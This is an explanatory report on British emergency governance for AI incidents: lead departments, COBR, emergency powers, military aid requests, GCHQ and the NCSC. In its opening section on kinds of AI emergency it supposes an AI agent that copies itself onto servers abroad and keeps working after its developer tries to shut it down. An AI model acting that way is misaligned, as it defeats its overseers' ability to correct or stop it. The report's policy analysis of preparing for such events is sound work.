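# Military aid, GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre in a British AI emergency

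## Who is in charge in a British emergency

In the United Kingdom, civilians run the response to emergencies at home. Police, councils and health bodies deal with most of them locally. When an emergency is too big for them, a government department handles the national part of the response. For the most serious emergencies, ministers meet in COBR, a Cabinet committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The armed forces help if a Defence minister approves a request. A specialist body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also helps respond to serious cyber incidents. It is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and publishes security advice for everyone from families to large companies.

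An AI emergency could make demands on all of these bodies at once. The people best able to work out what had happened might be in an intelligence agency, while the minister answerable for the damage would be elsewhere in government and the armed forces would be waiting for a request for help. It is hard to judge whether this division would help or hinder the response without first knowing who is responsible for what.

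### Three kinds of AI emergency

An AI emergency is a sudden, serious harm or threat caused by an AI system that is used as a weapon, fails, or acts outside human control.

Attacks that use AI have already happened. One hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, in late November 2026. Officials took its online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. Four days later, Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, confirmed to a committee of MPs that the attack had used AI (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). He did not say whether human hackers had used AI to help them or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself, and his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI.

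A widely used system can fail without being attacked. Suppose many banks screen payments with the same AI model, and a faulty update makes it block wages and rent across the country for two days.

Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their intentions. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers abroad and keeps working after its developer has tried to shut it down.

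In the first hours, a fault and an attack may be hard to tell apart. A bank whose payments have stopped doesn't know at once whether it has a bad update or an intruder. This makes it hard to decide who should lead, because in the British system that depends a good deal on what has gone wrong.

### The lead department

The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments, names a lead government department for each type of emergency. That department plans for the risk and runs the central government response if it occurs. It is usually the department that already makes policy in the area. The lead can also pass from one department to another. For example, the environment department leads while a flood is happening, and the local government ministry leads the recovery.

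The published list, the UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), has 46 types of emergency. Cyber attack and major software failure are not among them. They appear only as possible causes of disruption to something else, and the lead follows the service that has stopped working. Some of the department names have since changed, but the pattern is clear enough:

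| What the emergency disrupts | Who leads the response |
|---|---|
| Financial services | Treasury |
| Health and social care | Department of Health and Social Care in England; the devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland |
| Electricity, gas and fuel | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, except in Northern Ireland |
| Telecommunications | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
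| Air and sea transport | Department for Transport, jointly with the Home Office if the cause is malicious |
| Space-based services | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, jointly with the Ministry of Defence if the cause is malicious |
| Government services with no other entry | No named lead; the Cabinet Office supports the response |
| The armed forces and the defence sector | Ministry of Defence |

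The public list has no separate entry for AI, although the government left a small number of risks off it for national security reasons. So the Treasury would lead on the imagined payments failure. The attack on the pensions department would seem to fall under the entry that names no lead department. A faulty model used by banks, hospitals and telephone companies would have three lead departments from the start in England alone, and more once it affected patients in Glasgow or Cardiff.

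The lead department is harder to identify when an emergency is malicious. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's crisis management manual, gives the Home Office the lead in the immediate operational response to a terrorist attack "or other significant national security incident". An AI-enabled attack on the banks by a hostile state could therefore fall to the Treasury under one document and to the Home Office under the other. One sensible interpretation is that officials might split the work, with the Home Office handling police and intelligence matters and the Treasury keeping money moving.

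If it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister's Office on the choice and coordinates the response in the meantime, taking the lead itself where necessary. The Amber Book describes such cases as rare and gives the example of a fuel shortage that turns into public disorder. An AI system that is out of human control but has not yet affected a hospital or power station looks like another such case.

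### From the local response to COBR

The Amber Book, which the Cabinet Office reissued under that name in April 2025, sets out three levels of response. They follow the principle of subsidiarity, which means that people should take decisions at the lowest appropriate level and coordinate at the highest necessary one.

At the local level, the emergency services, councils and health bodies work together in a Strategic Co-ordinating Group. Central government mostly watches, through a liaison officer. At the next level, when an emergency hits several sectors or severely damages one, the lead department responds. It gathers the facts, writes the plan, briefs the press and answers to Parliament.

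COBR is for emergencies with national and cascading effects that the lead department can't coordinate alone. One guiding threshold is "a rare and/or unique event" that differs greatly from what officials had planned for, which would cover almost any serious AI emergency for some years. The lead department keeps its role during a COBR response and supplies the expertise. In a crisis that threatens the whole system, as Covid-19 did, the Cabinet Office takes on its own leadership role.

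A department, a local responder or the Cabinet Office's round-the-clock watchkeepers raise the alarm. The Cabinet Office assesses how serious the incident is, how many sectors it affects and whether it is more than the lead department can handle. It then advises the Prime Minister's Office, which decides whether to activate COBR. The government does not presume that COBR should be called, but in cases of doubt it advises activating COBR and standing it down later if need be. The Prime Minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the lead department's Secretary of State normally chairs it. Membership varies with the crisis, and what the ministers agree binds the whole government.

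Building the response from the bottom up suits a flood, which happens in a known area with its own responders. It suits an attack on a shared computer service less well, since the fault may be in a data centre that no local responder has heard of. But local responders still have to deal with the effects. If an AI failure knocks out ambulance dispatch, they have to find other ways to send ambulances, even if COBR is coordinating the national response.

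### The Civil Contingencies Act

The legal footing for all this is the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, which has one part for local planning and another for emergency powers.

Part 1 sorts local responders into two categories. Category 1 contains the core responders, including the emergency services, local authorities and NHS bodies. They must assess the risk of emergencies, keep plans for dealing with them and continuing their own work, and maintain arrangements to warn and advise the public. Category 2 responders, such as utilities and transport companies, have a lighter duty to cooperate and share information. A minister can order a Category 1 responder to use its functions in an emergency. If there is no time for a formal order, the minister can give a written direction that lasts up to 21 days. The UK government's *The Little Amber Book* (2025), a summary of the main manual, makes clear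 that the armed forces are in neither category and that the Act does not bind them.

Under Part 2 of the Act the government can make temporary law, in the form of emergency regulations. The King makes them by Order in Council, or a senior minister does so if waiting for the Order would cause serious delay. Three conditions apply:

- an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur;
- the new provision is necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it;
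- the need is urgent.

The person making the regulations must also be satisfied that they are proportionate and compatible with human rights law. Necessity has a fairly broad meaning, so ministers may duplicate a power they already have if relying on it would risk serious delay, or if they can't find out in time whether it would work.

An "emergency" means a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes only death, illness, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. An event qualifies because of what it does or may do, whether or not an AI system caused it, and it may take place abroad. A runaway AI agent on foreign servers would count if it might bring down British communications.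 A huge theft of personal records that interrupted no service probably would not count, unless it amounted to war or terrorism.

Once the conditions are met, the regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Ministers can use them to requisition property, forbid travel, suspend other laws, or enable the Defence Council, the body at the head of the armed forces, to authorise a deployment. They can't impose military service, ban strikes, create offences that carry more than three months in prison or amend the Human Rights Act. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, or within seven days of reaching Parliament if both Houses haven't approved them.

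No government had used these powers by April 2025, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The UK government treats them as a last resort, after existing law and fast-track legislation. There would also be gaps in how they apply to AI companies.

### The organisations and their ministers

The Ministry of Defence runs the armed forces and answers to the Defence Secretary. At home it works under civil primacy, the rule that civilian authorities stay in charge of an emergency even when troops are helping. Officials should ask for military help only as a last resort. On the government's 2023 list of lead departments, the ministry leads on little beyond its own bases, nuclear installations and forces. The Foreign Office leads even on threats to British sovereign territory.

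GCHQ intercepts communications and works on cyber security. Its director answers to the Foreign Secretary. It is a civilian agency, so putting it in charge of something does not put the military in charge. Objections to secrecy are separate from objections to using soldiers in domestic life, and an arrangement can be open to only one of them.

The NCSC is the part of GCHQ that deals with the public, and it leads the response to nationally significant cyber incidents. It reports through GCHQ to the Foreign Secretary. It does much of its work in the open. In November 2026, for example, it warned in *Cyber chief* that the country would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

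The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, including hacking. AISI describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry for research, digital policy and telecommunications, which would make the technology secretary its minister.

That line of responsibility had become blurred by the autumn of 2026, and in a crisis somebody would have to know whose instructions the AI Security Institute takes. The Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published a speech by the AI minister, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), which suggests that ministers had reorganised the science department while the institute's website kept the old name. The Cabinet Office also announced the institute's new vice-chair, in *Dr Jade Leung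 appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November the institute published a letter from its directors directly to the Prime Minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

### Technical lead and emergency lead

An emergency of this sort has a technical lead and an emergency lead. The technical lead is the body that works out what has happened to the affected systems and how to contain it. The emergency lead is the minister who, with their department, is answerable for the whole response, including its effects on people and the economy. In a serious cyber attack on hospitals, the NCSC would normally be the technical lead and the Health Secretary the emergency lead. The NCSC can tell a hospital which machines to disconnect, but it should not decide which operations to cancel.

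The Amber Book makes a version of this distinction for malicious crises, in which the government separates finding and responding to the perpetrators from managing the consequences. Elsewhere, though, it puts the lead department in charge of both the cause of a crisis and its main impact. This works for many emergencies because the same officials understand both, as environment officials do when a river floods farmland. But Treasury officials who understand payments have no particular reason to know why an AI model has started refusing them.

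The technical lead and the emergency lead also work at different speeds. In the Amber Book's model timetable for COBR, ministers meet seven hours after the staff's first meeting of the day. The government can move faster than this in the opening phase, but work to contain an AI-assisted attack would often have to start before any minister had seen a paper. The technical lead therefore makes early decisions, such as shutting down a service that people depend on, that the emergency lead will later have to answer for.

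Expert advice also reaches COBR by separate routes. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies brings in scientists from inside and outside government. Its remit excludes information from the intelligence agencies, which comes through the Joint Intelligence Organisation. Knowledge about a dangerous AI model could arrive by either route or be split between them.

The emergency lead and the technical lead are hardest to assign in a loss-of-control emergency. The Cabinet Office would probably hold the emergency lead until the Prime Minister chose a department. The technical lead is hard to assign because the NCSC knows how to deal with network intruders, AISI knows how advanced models behave in tests, and the company that built the system may be the only one able to switch it off.

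## How a civil authority asks for military help

Military aid to the civil authorities (MACA) is the procedure by which councils, police forces, health bodies and government departments get help from the armed forces inside the United Kingdom. The civil authority makes a request, which a Defence minister normally has to approve. The rules are in *Joint Doctrine Publication 02, UK Operations*, a Ministry of Defence handbook for military officers and civilian officials. It uses "Defence" to mean the ministry and the armed forces together.

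The handbook's fourth edition dates from November 2021, and the Ministry of Defence's web page for it, *JDP 02, UK Operations* (2022), lists a minor amendment a year later. The ministry's *JCCN 1/25*, a 2025 concept note on command and control, still lists the handbook as a related publication. So the rules still seem to apply, but the organisations around them have changed a good deal.

The Standing Joint Command, a headquarters in Aldershot, handles requests and coordinates military help at home. The army's 2026 reorganisation left it with the job of defending the homeland, according to *fighting form*, an article in the army's magazine, Soldier. In the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), its commander, Lieutenant General Paul Griffiths, describes eight regional commands that have to keep in touch with 57 local resilience forums, the standing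 groups in which police, councils and other responders plan together. Air, maritime, space and missile defence are moving to another headquarters, which leaves Griffiths with security and resilience. The handbook has ten regional headquarters rather than eight, and its email address for the command differs from the one on the command's current web page, *Headquarters Standing Joint Command (UK) (HQ SJC (UK))*.

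### What a request has to show

The Ministry of Defence has four criteria, two of which are alternatives. Defence may help when:

- there is a definite need to act, and the tasks for the armed forces are clear; **and**
- the civil authority has discounted other options, including commercial firms, the voluntary sector and mutual aid (help from similar bodies elsewhere); **and either**
- the authority lacks the necessary capability, and it would be unreasonable or prohibitively expensive to expect it to develop one; **or**
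- the authority has some or all of the capability, but may not have it immediately or on the required scale, and the task is urgent enough to need rapid support from the ministry.

A request therefore has to meet three of the four. The tear-out summary at the front of the handbook leaves out the words "and either", so a duty official who read only that page could think that any one of the four was enough.

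The aftermath of Storms Desmond and Eva, in the winter of 2015, illustrates the last criterion. Commercial firms in Cumbria could survey and clear damaged roads, but they could not do all the work in the time available. Military engineers surveyed the routes and reopened some of them.

Defence ministers can temporarily waive the criteria in exceptional circumstances, such as an actual or potential catastrophe. They can also step in earlier than the criteria suggest, to stop a situation getting worse or avoid a bigger military commitment later.

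The armed forces don't usually keep people or equipment in reserve for this work. They use spare capacity, and the Ministry of Defence accepts that helping increasingly takes resources away from its other duties.

### From a written request to an activation order

Most local requests follow what the ministry calls the "bottom up" route. The civil authority writes down what it needs. The signatory is usually a police officer of at least chief superintendent rank, the chair of the Strategic Co-ordinating Group, or someone of similar standing in an organisation that the Civil Contingencies Act classes as a responder.

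On the form, the authority states how serious the situation is, what will happen if Defence refuses, which alternatives it has considered and how long the job will take. It also has to accept the cost and the liability. Regional liaison officers help fill in the form. According to the handbook, there are 31 of them: four from the Royal Navy, nine from the Royal Air Force and 18 joint officers, all from the army. They encourage the authority to ask for an effect and let Defence choose the means. For example, a council should ask for help moving 300 people out of a flooded estate by dusk and let the military decide whether to send lorries or boats. The liaison officer also passes a draft to the Standing Joint Command so that its staff can start planning before the formal request arrives.

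The lead government department looks at the request next. It considers the money, the availability of mutual aid and commercial help, and the effect on reputations. If it agrees, one of its own ministers has to approve the request before it goes to the Ministry of Defence. Officials there check it against the criteria and the law, and advise Defence ministers on five considerations:

- **Policy:** does the request comply with Defence policy?
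- **Politics:** is there a political imperative or direction to do the task?
- **Precedent:** has Defence done something similar before? If so, it is more likely to agree, and agreeing now makes later requests harder to refuse.
- **Law:** do the armed forces have the power to deploy, and would the work itself be lawful?
- **Capacity and capability:** can Defence actually do it?

If the Defence minister agrees, the ministry issues an activation order, which authorises the services to assemble people and equipment and usually puts them under the Standing Joint Command. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments have the extra step of sending their requests through the Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland Office in London.

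The "top down" route starts with the lead department or COBR. Ministry of Defence staff still establish who will pay and who will be liable, and they weigh the job against other military commitments. But if ministers decide in COBR that they want military help, and a Defence minister is there to accept, the department doesn't need to make a separate ministerial request, and the paperwork follows later. This route can be fast. On Friday 30 October 2020 the Prime Minister told the ministry to help test the whole of Liverpool for Covid-19, and by Monday an engineer brigade had a plan and a headquarters in the city.

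### The legal basis

The Ministry of Defence gives three possible legal bases for a deployment at home. The usual one for military work is the Royal Prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without an Act of Parliament. No law defines military work, though bomb disposal plainly qualifies. Officials ask whether the forces train people for a task, whether those people do it as their day job and whether it has traditionally counted as military.

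To replace civilian workers with soldiers, for example when ambulance crews strike, the ministry needs a Defence Council Order under the Emergency Powers Act 1964. The work must be urgent and of national importance, a minister must authorise it, and two members of the Defence Council should sign on the same day.

The other possibility is emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act.

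Ministerial approval has one important exception, a standing order from 1983 that lets a local commander act in a disaster without asking anyone if there is an imminent threat to life, distress to relieve or significant property to protect. "Imminent" here means that there is no time to consult superiors or plan in detail. The local commander is the most senior person on the spot, even if that person is a private, and must tell the chain of command as soon as practicable.

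The order's wording does not exclude computer networks, but the exception would probably be of little use in a cyberattack. It suits soldiers who are close enough to a collapsing flood wall to start carrying sandbags. A cyber specialist a hundred miles away can't work on a hospital's computers until somebody arranges access, which usually leaves time to phone for approval.

### Who pays

Treasury rules stop the Ministry of Defence from giving its services away or making a profit from other departments. It has three levels of charge, and full cost is the default.

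| Charge | What the ministry recovers | When it usually applies |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Direct and indirect costs, including basic pay | Planned, repeated or long-running support; recovery work; cases where the authority could have made other arrangements |
| Marginal | Only the extra costs, such as travel, fuel and food | Response to a live emergency after a Strategic Co-ordinating Group asks for help; military planners |
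| Zero | Nothing | Imminent threat to life, distress or significant property; liaison officers and military assessment teams |

The charge can rise during an operation, typically from marginal to full cost as the response turns into recovery. Defence ministers can reduce or waive it in the national interest. The ministry doesn't promise an estimate in advance, so an authority may have to agree to pay before it knows the amount.

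The handbook also bars Defence from competing with commercial firms or serving as a cheaper substitute for them. Many companies sell help with cyberattacks, while few sell river rescues, so a request for help with a cyberattack would immediately raise both this restriction and the requirement to rule out commercial options.

### What cyber help Defence can offer

The Ministry of Defence's handbook lists eight areas of specialist support: cyber and electromagnetic activities, bomb disposal, scientific advice, surveillance, communications, logistics, engineering and medicine. It covers cyber only briefly. Requests for help with cyber defence, including help from Defence Digital Rapid Response Teams, typically reach the ministry through the NCSC under an existing memorandum of understanding. A headquarters at Corsham in Wiltshire coordinates the mobilisation of cyber reservists. The handbook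 doesn't give the number of specialists available or how soon they could start, although it says that military communications teams should be working within 48 hours.

Lieutenant General Sir Charles Collins, a deputy chief of the defence staff, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that Defence Digital, which gave the response teams their name, is now called digital and data and sits in the National Armaments Directorate. It monitors the ministry's networks around the clock, and any specialists sent to help a civilian organisation might well be taken off that work. The web page *Headquarters Standing Joint Command (UK) (HQ SJC (UK))* mentions cyberattacks among the risks that the country should prepare for, but doesn't include cyber in its list of six kinds of support. The closest is help with disruption to national infrastructure or systems, and the example given is fuel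 deliveries.

Cyber reservists can bring useful skills from their civilian jobs, but the Ministry of Defence notes that reservists in general may already be working on the crisis for their civilian employers. Calling up a security engineer could take her away from a company that is under attack. The UK Defence Journal reported that Collins also told the committee about a "reinforcement reserve" of specialists drawn largely from industry, which would presumably have the same problem. Reservists can volunteer for up to 14 days without formal mobilisation if their employers agree, but the forces keep few of them available at short notice for work in Britain. Civilian staff at the ministry can also volunteer.

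The military structure above these people is new. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence replaced Strategic Command with the Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, which stands alongside the navy, army and air force. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament emphasised the new command's leadership on cyber and said that military networks had needed protection from more than 90,000 attacks short of war in two years. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review also called for a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to run defensive cyber operations and coordinate offensive ones. The Ministry of Defence has since set up a Defence Cyber & Electromagnetic Force, which looks like the same idea under another name. These changes don't obviously affect how a civil authority asks for help, but they may affect who responds.

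The Ministry of Defence and GCHQ run the National Cyber Force together, with people from the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and the ministry's science laboratory. It carries out offensive operations, getting into the systems of hostile states, terrorists and criminals to disrupt what they are doing. It does not repair British companies' systems, but it might be able to interfere with the servers an attack was coming from. Ministers would have to authorise that separately from any military aid. If the attackers had rented the servers from a hosting company in Germany, asking the company to switch them off might work better.

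The handbook doesn't make clear whether Defence has ever sent specialists to a civilian cyber incident under the MACA procedure. The cases it describes include floods, an ambulance strike, the pandemic, a missing girl and security for the 2021 G7 summit. These would be of little help to an official advising a minister on precedent.

The handbook also leaves some doubt about which department should lead. The Ministry of Defence leads against external military threats and supports other departments in domestic emergencies. An attack on the power grid by a foreign army's hackers has features of both. In a table of responsibilities, the Ministry of Defence assigns cyber defence to the Foreign Office, presumably because GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary. But if homes lost power in England, the energy department would lead and would have to make the request.

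### A request from an electricity company

Imagine a private company that distributes electricity in northern England. Early one Saturday, its staff find intruders in the network that controls its substations. AI agents are carrying out the attack without breaks, and when staff close one way in, the agents try another within minutes. Nobody has lost power yet. The company's security contractor has several other clients under attack, and the board wants military cyber specialists.

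The board can't ask the armed forces for help directly, because a commercial company's request has to go through the lead department, in this case the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. This is because a minister has to be answerable for bringing the armed forces into a private business, and some part of government has to accept the bill and may have to protect the Ministry of Defence against claims. Free or cheap help from the state also gives one company an advantage over others, which can raise legal problems.

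The request would normally also go through the NCSC, because it is for cyber help. The handbook doesn't explain how the two routes fit together. It would be sensible for the NCSC to judge whether a military team could add anything, and for the energy department to provide ministerial backing and the money. If each waited for the other to act, the company could lose most of Saturday to the delay.

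| Step | Who signs or decides | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Write the request | A senior person at the company, or the chair of the Strategic Co-ordinating Group | Finding out enough about the intrusion to say what help is needed |
| Check the alternatives | Energy department officials, with advice from the NCSC | Calling security firms and other electricity companies |
| Approve the request | An energy minister | Agreeing to cover an unknown cost and possible claims |
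| Assess the request | Ministry of Defence officials | Checking the law and finding specialists who can be spared |
| Authorise the help | A Defence minister | Reaching the minister and settling any objections |
| Activate the team | The Ministry of Defence | Assembling people, arranging access and learning the company's equipment |

Claims for damage could be the hardest issue. A specialist who disconnects the wrong controller could black out a city, which is far more damage than a soldier does by putting a sandbag in the wrong place. The Ministry of Defence would want to know beforehand who would pay for it.

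The legal basis should be simpler. The team would be doing work it trains for and does every day on military networks, so the Royal Prerogative would probably cover it. If the company also wanted 50 soldiers to reinstall software on office laptops, that would look more like ordinary civilian work and might need a Defence Council Order.

The energy department would have to pay the Ministry of Defence. It could expect to pay marginal cost if the local Strategic Co-ordinating Group had asked for help with a live emergency. But the ministry could argue for full cost, because the company charges its customers for electricity and might have arranged more commercial support in advance. If a blackout were about to put lives at risk, there might be no charge. The handbook doesn't say whether the department could pass the bill on to the company, though a minister who had to explain the payment to Parliament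 would surely want to try.

The department could save time by first asking for a military assessment team, which advises on what Defence could do. A senior official or officer in the Ministry of Defence can approve one without going to a minister, and there is no charge. A couple of specialists might then be looking at the company's records on Saturday afternoon while Whitehall was still considering the main request. They could advise, but they couldn't take over the work of removing the intruders. Apart from some army engineers, the forces don't keep assessment teams at readiness, so getting one depends on who is available.

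The other way to ask is through COBR. If ministers were already meeting there because several companies were under attack, the Defence minister could accept the request then. That would skip several steps in the table, though someone would still have to find the specialists.

### Last resort when an attack moves in hours

There is a good case for keeping military help as a last resort. AI agents can attack many targets at once, and the ministry's own networks would probably be among them. If Defence sent its specialists to the first company that asked, it might have none left for the second or for itself. Military specialists may also not be the best people for the job, because someone who has spent ten years protecting substations will know things about them that a very good military cyber operator doesn't.

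Showing that nobody else can help takes time, and it takes longest when everyone is under attack. In an ordinary week, officials could find out in an hour that a security firm was available, but during a national wave of attacks they might spend the day calling firms without getting an answer.

An authority can qualify for military help if the help it already has is too slow or too small, and ministers can act early or waive the criteria. The rules would allow a Defence minister to help the electricity company by lunchtime. But the officials preparing the request wouldn't know whether the minister would use that freedom, so they would probably collect the evidence anyway.

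The requirement for a clear task is harder to meet in a cyber incident. The handbook's sample request is for a flood and covers where the barriers should go, how many the authority needs and by when. Nobody can give that kind of detail at the start of an intrusion. The practice of asking for an effect helps, because "find" and "deny" are both on the ministry's list of useful words. The company could ask Defence to find the intruders in its control network and deny them access.

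That task becomes less clear if the agents move into another network, such as that of a supplier in Glasgow. The team would need the supplier's permission to follow them, because the electricity company can't consent to a search of somebody else's computers. Defence would also expect a request for help in Scotland to come through the Scotland Office, and the agents could move again before this second request was finished.

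The Ministry of Defence can already help civilians faster in some emergencies because it has agreed the terms with the civilian bodies beforehand. When the police find a suspicious device, they call a military operations centre in Didcot directly, and the centre sends the best-placed team. The senior police officer at the scene remains in charge. A similar agreement lets a military aircraft recovery squadron go to a civilian air crash without specific permission from the ministry, and civilians keep control there too.

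A cyber version would have to specify which companies could call for help, which systems a military team could work on and who would pay if the team caused a blackout. The memorandum with the NCSC may already cover some of this, but the handbook doesn't give its terms. No agreement would create more specialists, so if the electricity company and a military network needed the same people at the same time, Defence ministers would still have to choose between them.

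## Covid-19, the Channel crossings and plans for home defence

During the Covid-19 pandemic the armed forces did a great deal of work for hospitals, councils and government departments, while civilians stayed in charge. In 2022 the government went further and put the Ministry of Defence in command of an operation in the English Channel that Border Force, the civilian agency that polices the border, had run. Since 2024 officials have also been planning for a conflict in which civilians would help the military.

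An AI emergency might call for any of these arrangements. If what looked like a breakdown turned out to be an attack, the government might have to switch from one arrangement to another during the response.

### Operation Rescript

Operation Rescript was the armed forces' response to Covid-19 at home. On 18 March 2020 the Ministry of Defence announced a Covid Support Force and put 20,000 people on standby. About 4,000 were at work on most days that spring, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Manpower or mindset* (2021). The ministry cut the standby force to 7,500 in late May. It had carried out 163 tasks by 1 June 2020, and by 12 January 2021 it had received 485 requests for help, 400 of them for the domestic response.

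The ordinary approval process could not easily have handled that many requests. Early in the crisis Ben Wallace, the Defence Secretary, let requests be approved at the lowest practicable level if they were neither novel nor contentious. A tenth request for help at a testing site, for example, could then be approved quickly. Such delegation would be less useful in an AI emergency, because for some years almost every request would be novel.

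Military staff helped build the temporary Nightingale hospitals and delivered protective equipment. By the end of May 2020, 1,500 of them were working on testing, and the mobile units had tested more than 310,000 people. The army's 77 Brigade helped a Cabinet Office unit counter false rumours.

The military planners may be more relevant to an AI emergency. From February or March 2020, senior officers worked inside Whitehall departments, helping officials to plan and to set up a chain of command. Dozens more joined the local resilience forums and the emergency centres in Scotland and Wales. Later, ten planners worked in the national vaccine taskforce and another 170 helped to organise vaccinations around the country. The Defence Committee concluded that the forces' unique contribution was "mindset rather than manpower". The planners were useful because they had trained to make plans with poor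 information and then carry them out.

That kind of help doesn't depend on understanding the technology. If an AI failure stopped benefit payments, for example, a military planner could help to organise emergency cash through post offices.

The committee thought the government should have called on these skills sooner. The delay was partly because some departments had never seen a request for military aid. Wallace said that the environment department and the Home Office were used to the process from floods and security work, while others had to learn it during the pandemic. Treasury officials dealing with a failure of bank payments might well have to learn it during the emergency too.

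### Who was in charge during the pandemic

Wallace told the committee that "in this country we do not come along and impose". Military staff said they had deliberately taken a "humble" approach, supporting civilian bodies without directing them. These accounts come from the forces and their minister, who had reasons to stress their restraint. But the committee, which wanted the government to use the military earlier, did not find that the military had taken over.

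The mass testing of Liverpool in November 2020 is the hardest case to classify. The Defence Committee credits Defence with "leading the roll-out" of mass testing in England, which began in Liverpool. Hundreds of military personnel later went to Manchester, Kent, Yorkshire and Lancashire to do the same. The armed forces were therefore leading a large public health task, at least in organising the work, but ministers still decided the testing policy and the accompanying restrictions.

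The forces also tried to reduce the need for their help by training civilians. Major General Charles Stickland, who oversaw operations at the Ministry of Defence, said 150 RAF personnel had helped to start a testing scheme in Birmingham. When Nottingham wanted something similar, the ministry sent six people to train volunteers. In an AI emergency, the same approach might work in hospitals that had gone back to paper records, but probably not for repairing the model itself, because six people can't teach volunteers to do that in a few days.

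Civilians stayed in charge, but the response was not well organised. COBR met only four times between 24 January and 2 March 2020, which the committee called "inexplicable", and by mid-May it had stopped meeting about the pandemic. Ministers replaced it first with daily meetings and topic groups, and then with two new Cabinet committees. A Defence minister attended the one that handled operations. The committee could not establish why the government had abandoned its existing crisis machinery. One witness, the former head of civil contingencies Bruce Mann, suggested that staff might have lacked training for a crisis of that size.

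The official Covid-19 Inquiry has since pressed the government to improve its crisis response. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) lists changes ministers have made in line with the Inquiry's recommendations. They have strengthened the Cabinet Office's leadership in emergencies that affect the whole system and run the country's largest pandemic exercise. This is the government's own account, so it may be generous. Still, the changes it describes give more responsibility to civilians at the centre of government, not to the armed forces.

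The Defence Committee also warned against letting the military become the default first responder. Mann told it that an unplanned call to the forces was "a sign of failure" by the civil authorities. That seems a bit harsh for a new disease or an unforeseen AI failure, but it is fairer when a public body has known for years that it depends on one computer system and has no other way of doing its job.

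### Operation Isotrope

Operation Isotrope put the military in charge of the government's operation at sea in the Channel in 2022–23. The number of people crossing in small boats had risen from 8,486 in 2020 to 28,526 in 2021. According to Forces News' *MPs call for end point to military's role in Channel migrant crossings*, Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, approved plans in January 2022 for the military to take over command from Border Force. The Ministry of Defence would have "primacy", which meant directing the operation at sea, but not asylum policy or the work of the French police.

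The ministry was in command by July 2022, when James Heappey, the Armed Forces minister, explained the arrangement in the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022). He said Border Force needed more people and ships and could not get them immediately. The Royal Navy had some spare capacity because a contract to police fishing for the environment department had ended in late 2021. Military staff could also make the agencies work together better. Heappey acknowledged that the crossings had gone "right up the political agenda".

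The head of the Standing Joint Command, a lieutenant general, had overall command, and a commodore ran the operation day to day. The commodore and his staff worked from the Clandestine Channel Threat Command, an existing headquarters in the coastguard station above Dover. A rear admiral had considered moving the operation to the Joint Maritime Security Centre, which coordinates all the agencies with an interest in British waters, but chose to reinforce Dover. Military primacy therefore put a military staff in charge of a largely civilian organisation.

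The force was small. Heappey put the total at 189, not counting ships' crews, although the figures he listed add up to 180 (37 staff at the command, 36 other maritime personnel and 107 soldiers). The soldiers mostly did marshalling and stewarding where migrants came ashore in Kent. The navy supplied one offshore patrol vessel and up to four smaller patrol boats. These sat at the wrong height to take people off dinghies, so they did surveillance and command while other vessels made the transfers.

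### What military command changed

Heappey defined control as ensuring that nobody arrived without being escorted or intercepted at sea. The operation did well by that measure, with only one uncontrolled landing since the ministry took over, near Dungeness nuclear power station, where the civil nuclear police met the boat. But Border Force and the coastguard, with a lot of help from lifeboat volunteers, had already been intercepting 96 or 97 per cent of boats, and Heappey called the improvements "marginal". The busiest weeks of the year, in late summer, were still to come.

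By 12 July 2022, 13,729 people had arrived across the Channel that year. Heappey told the Defence Committee that the ministry had never promised to reduce the total, which depended on what happened in France and in the asylum system. One member, Dave Doogan, suggested that the military controlled only the end of each voyage, and Heappey agreed. Another, John Spellar, doubted that the public had understood the policy that way when the Home Office announced it.

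The Defence Committee had already published its main criticisms in *Operation Isotrope* (2022) on 11 March 2022, so it was judging the plan more than the results. It called the operation an "ill-defined policy, prematurely announced", as Perspective's *MPs call for clear end point to military management of small boat* reported. Spellar said that the armed forces could not become "a fourth blue light service", alongside the police, fire and ambulance services.

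MPs also feared for the navy's reputation. According to *MoD risks its reputation by countering migrant crossings, says report*, they worried that this was a job for civil authorities, that the navy had more pressing work, and that the law would leave it running a "taxi service". Tim Edmunds and Scott Edwards, two academics whose evidence SafeSeas published, had advised the committee that the navy was unlikely to transform the situation and should limit itself to assisting others.

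In July Heappey answered that the work was normal for ships assigned to home waters and had not disrupted training or maintenance. He agreed that Border Force ought to do the job in the long run. The committee had asked for a clear end point, but he could offer only a review in January 2023. Border Force was still recruiting, and a fully qualified officer takes about nine months to train, which the chair pointed out was longer than the time left. Some of the soldiers' jobs needed less training, so the Home Office could have filled those sooner, but the Ministry of Defence still couldn't leave until the Home Office had hired replacements.

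The same problem could arise after an AI failure. If military staff took over distributing emergency payments, they would have to stay until a civilian department had enough people to do it, and that department would have less reason to hurry while the military was doing the work.

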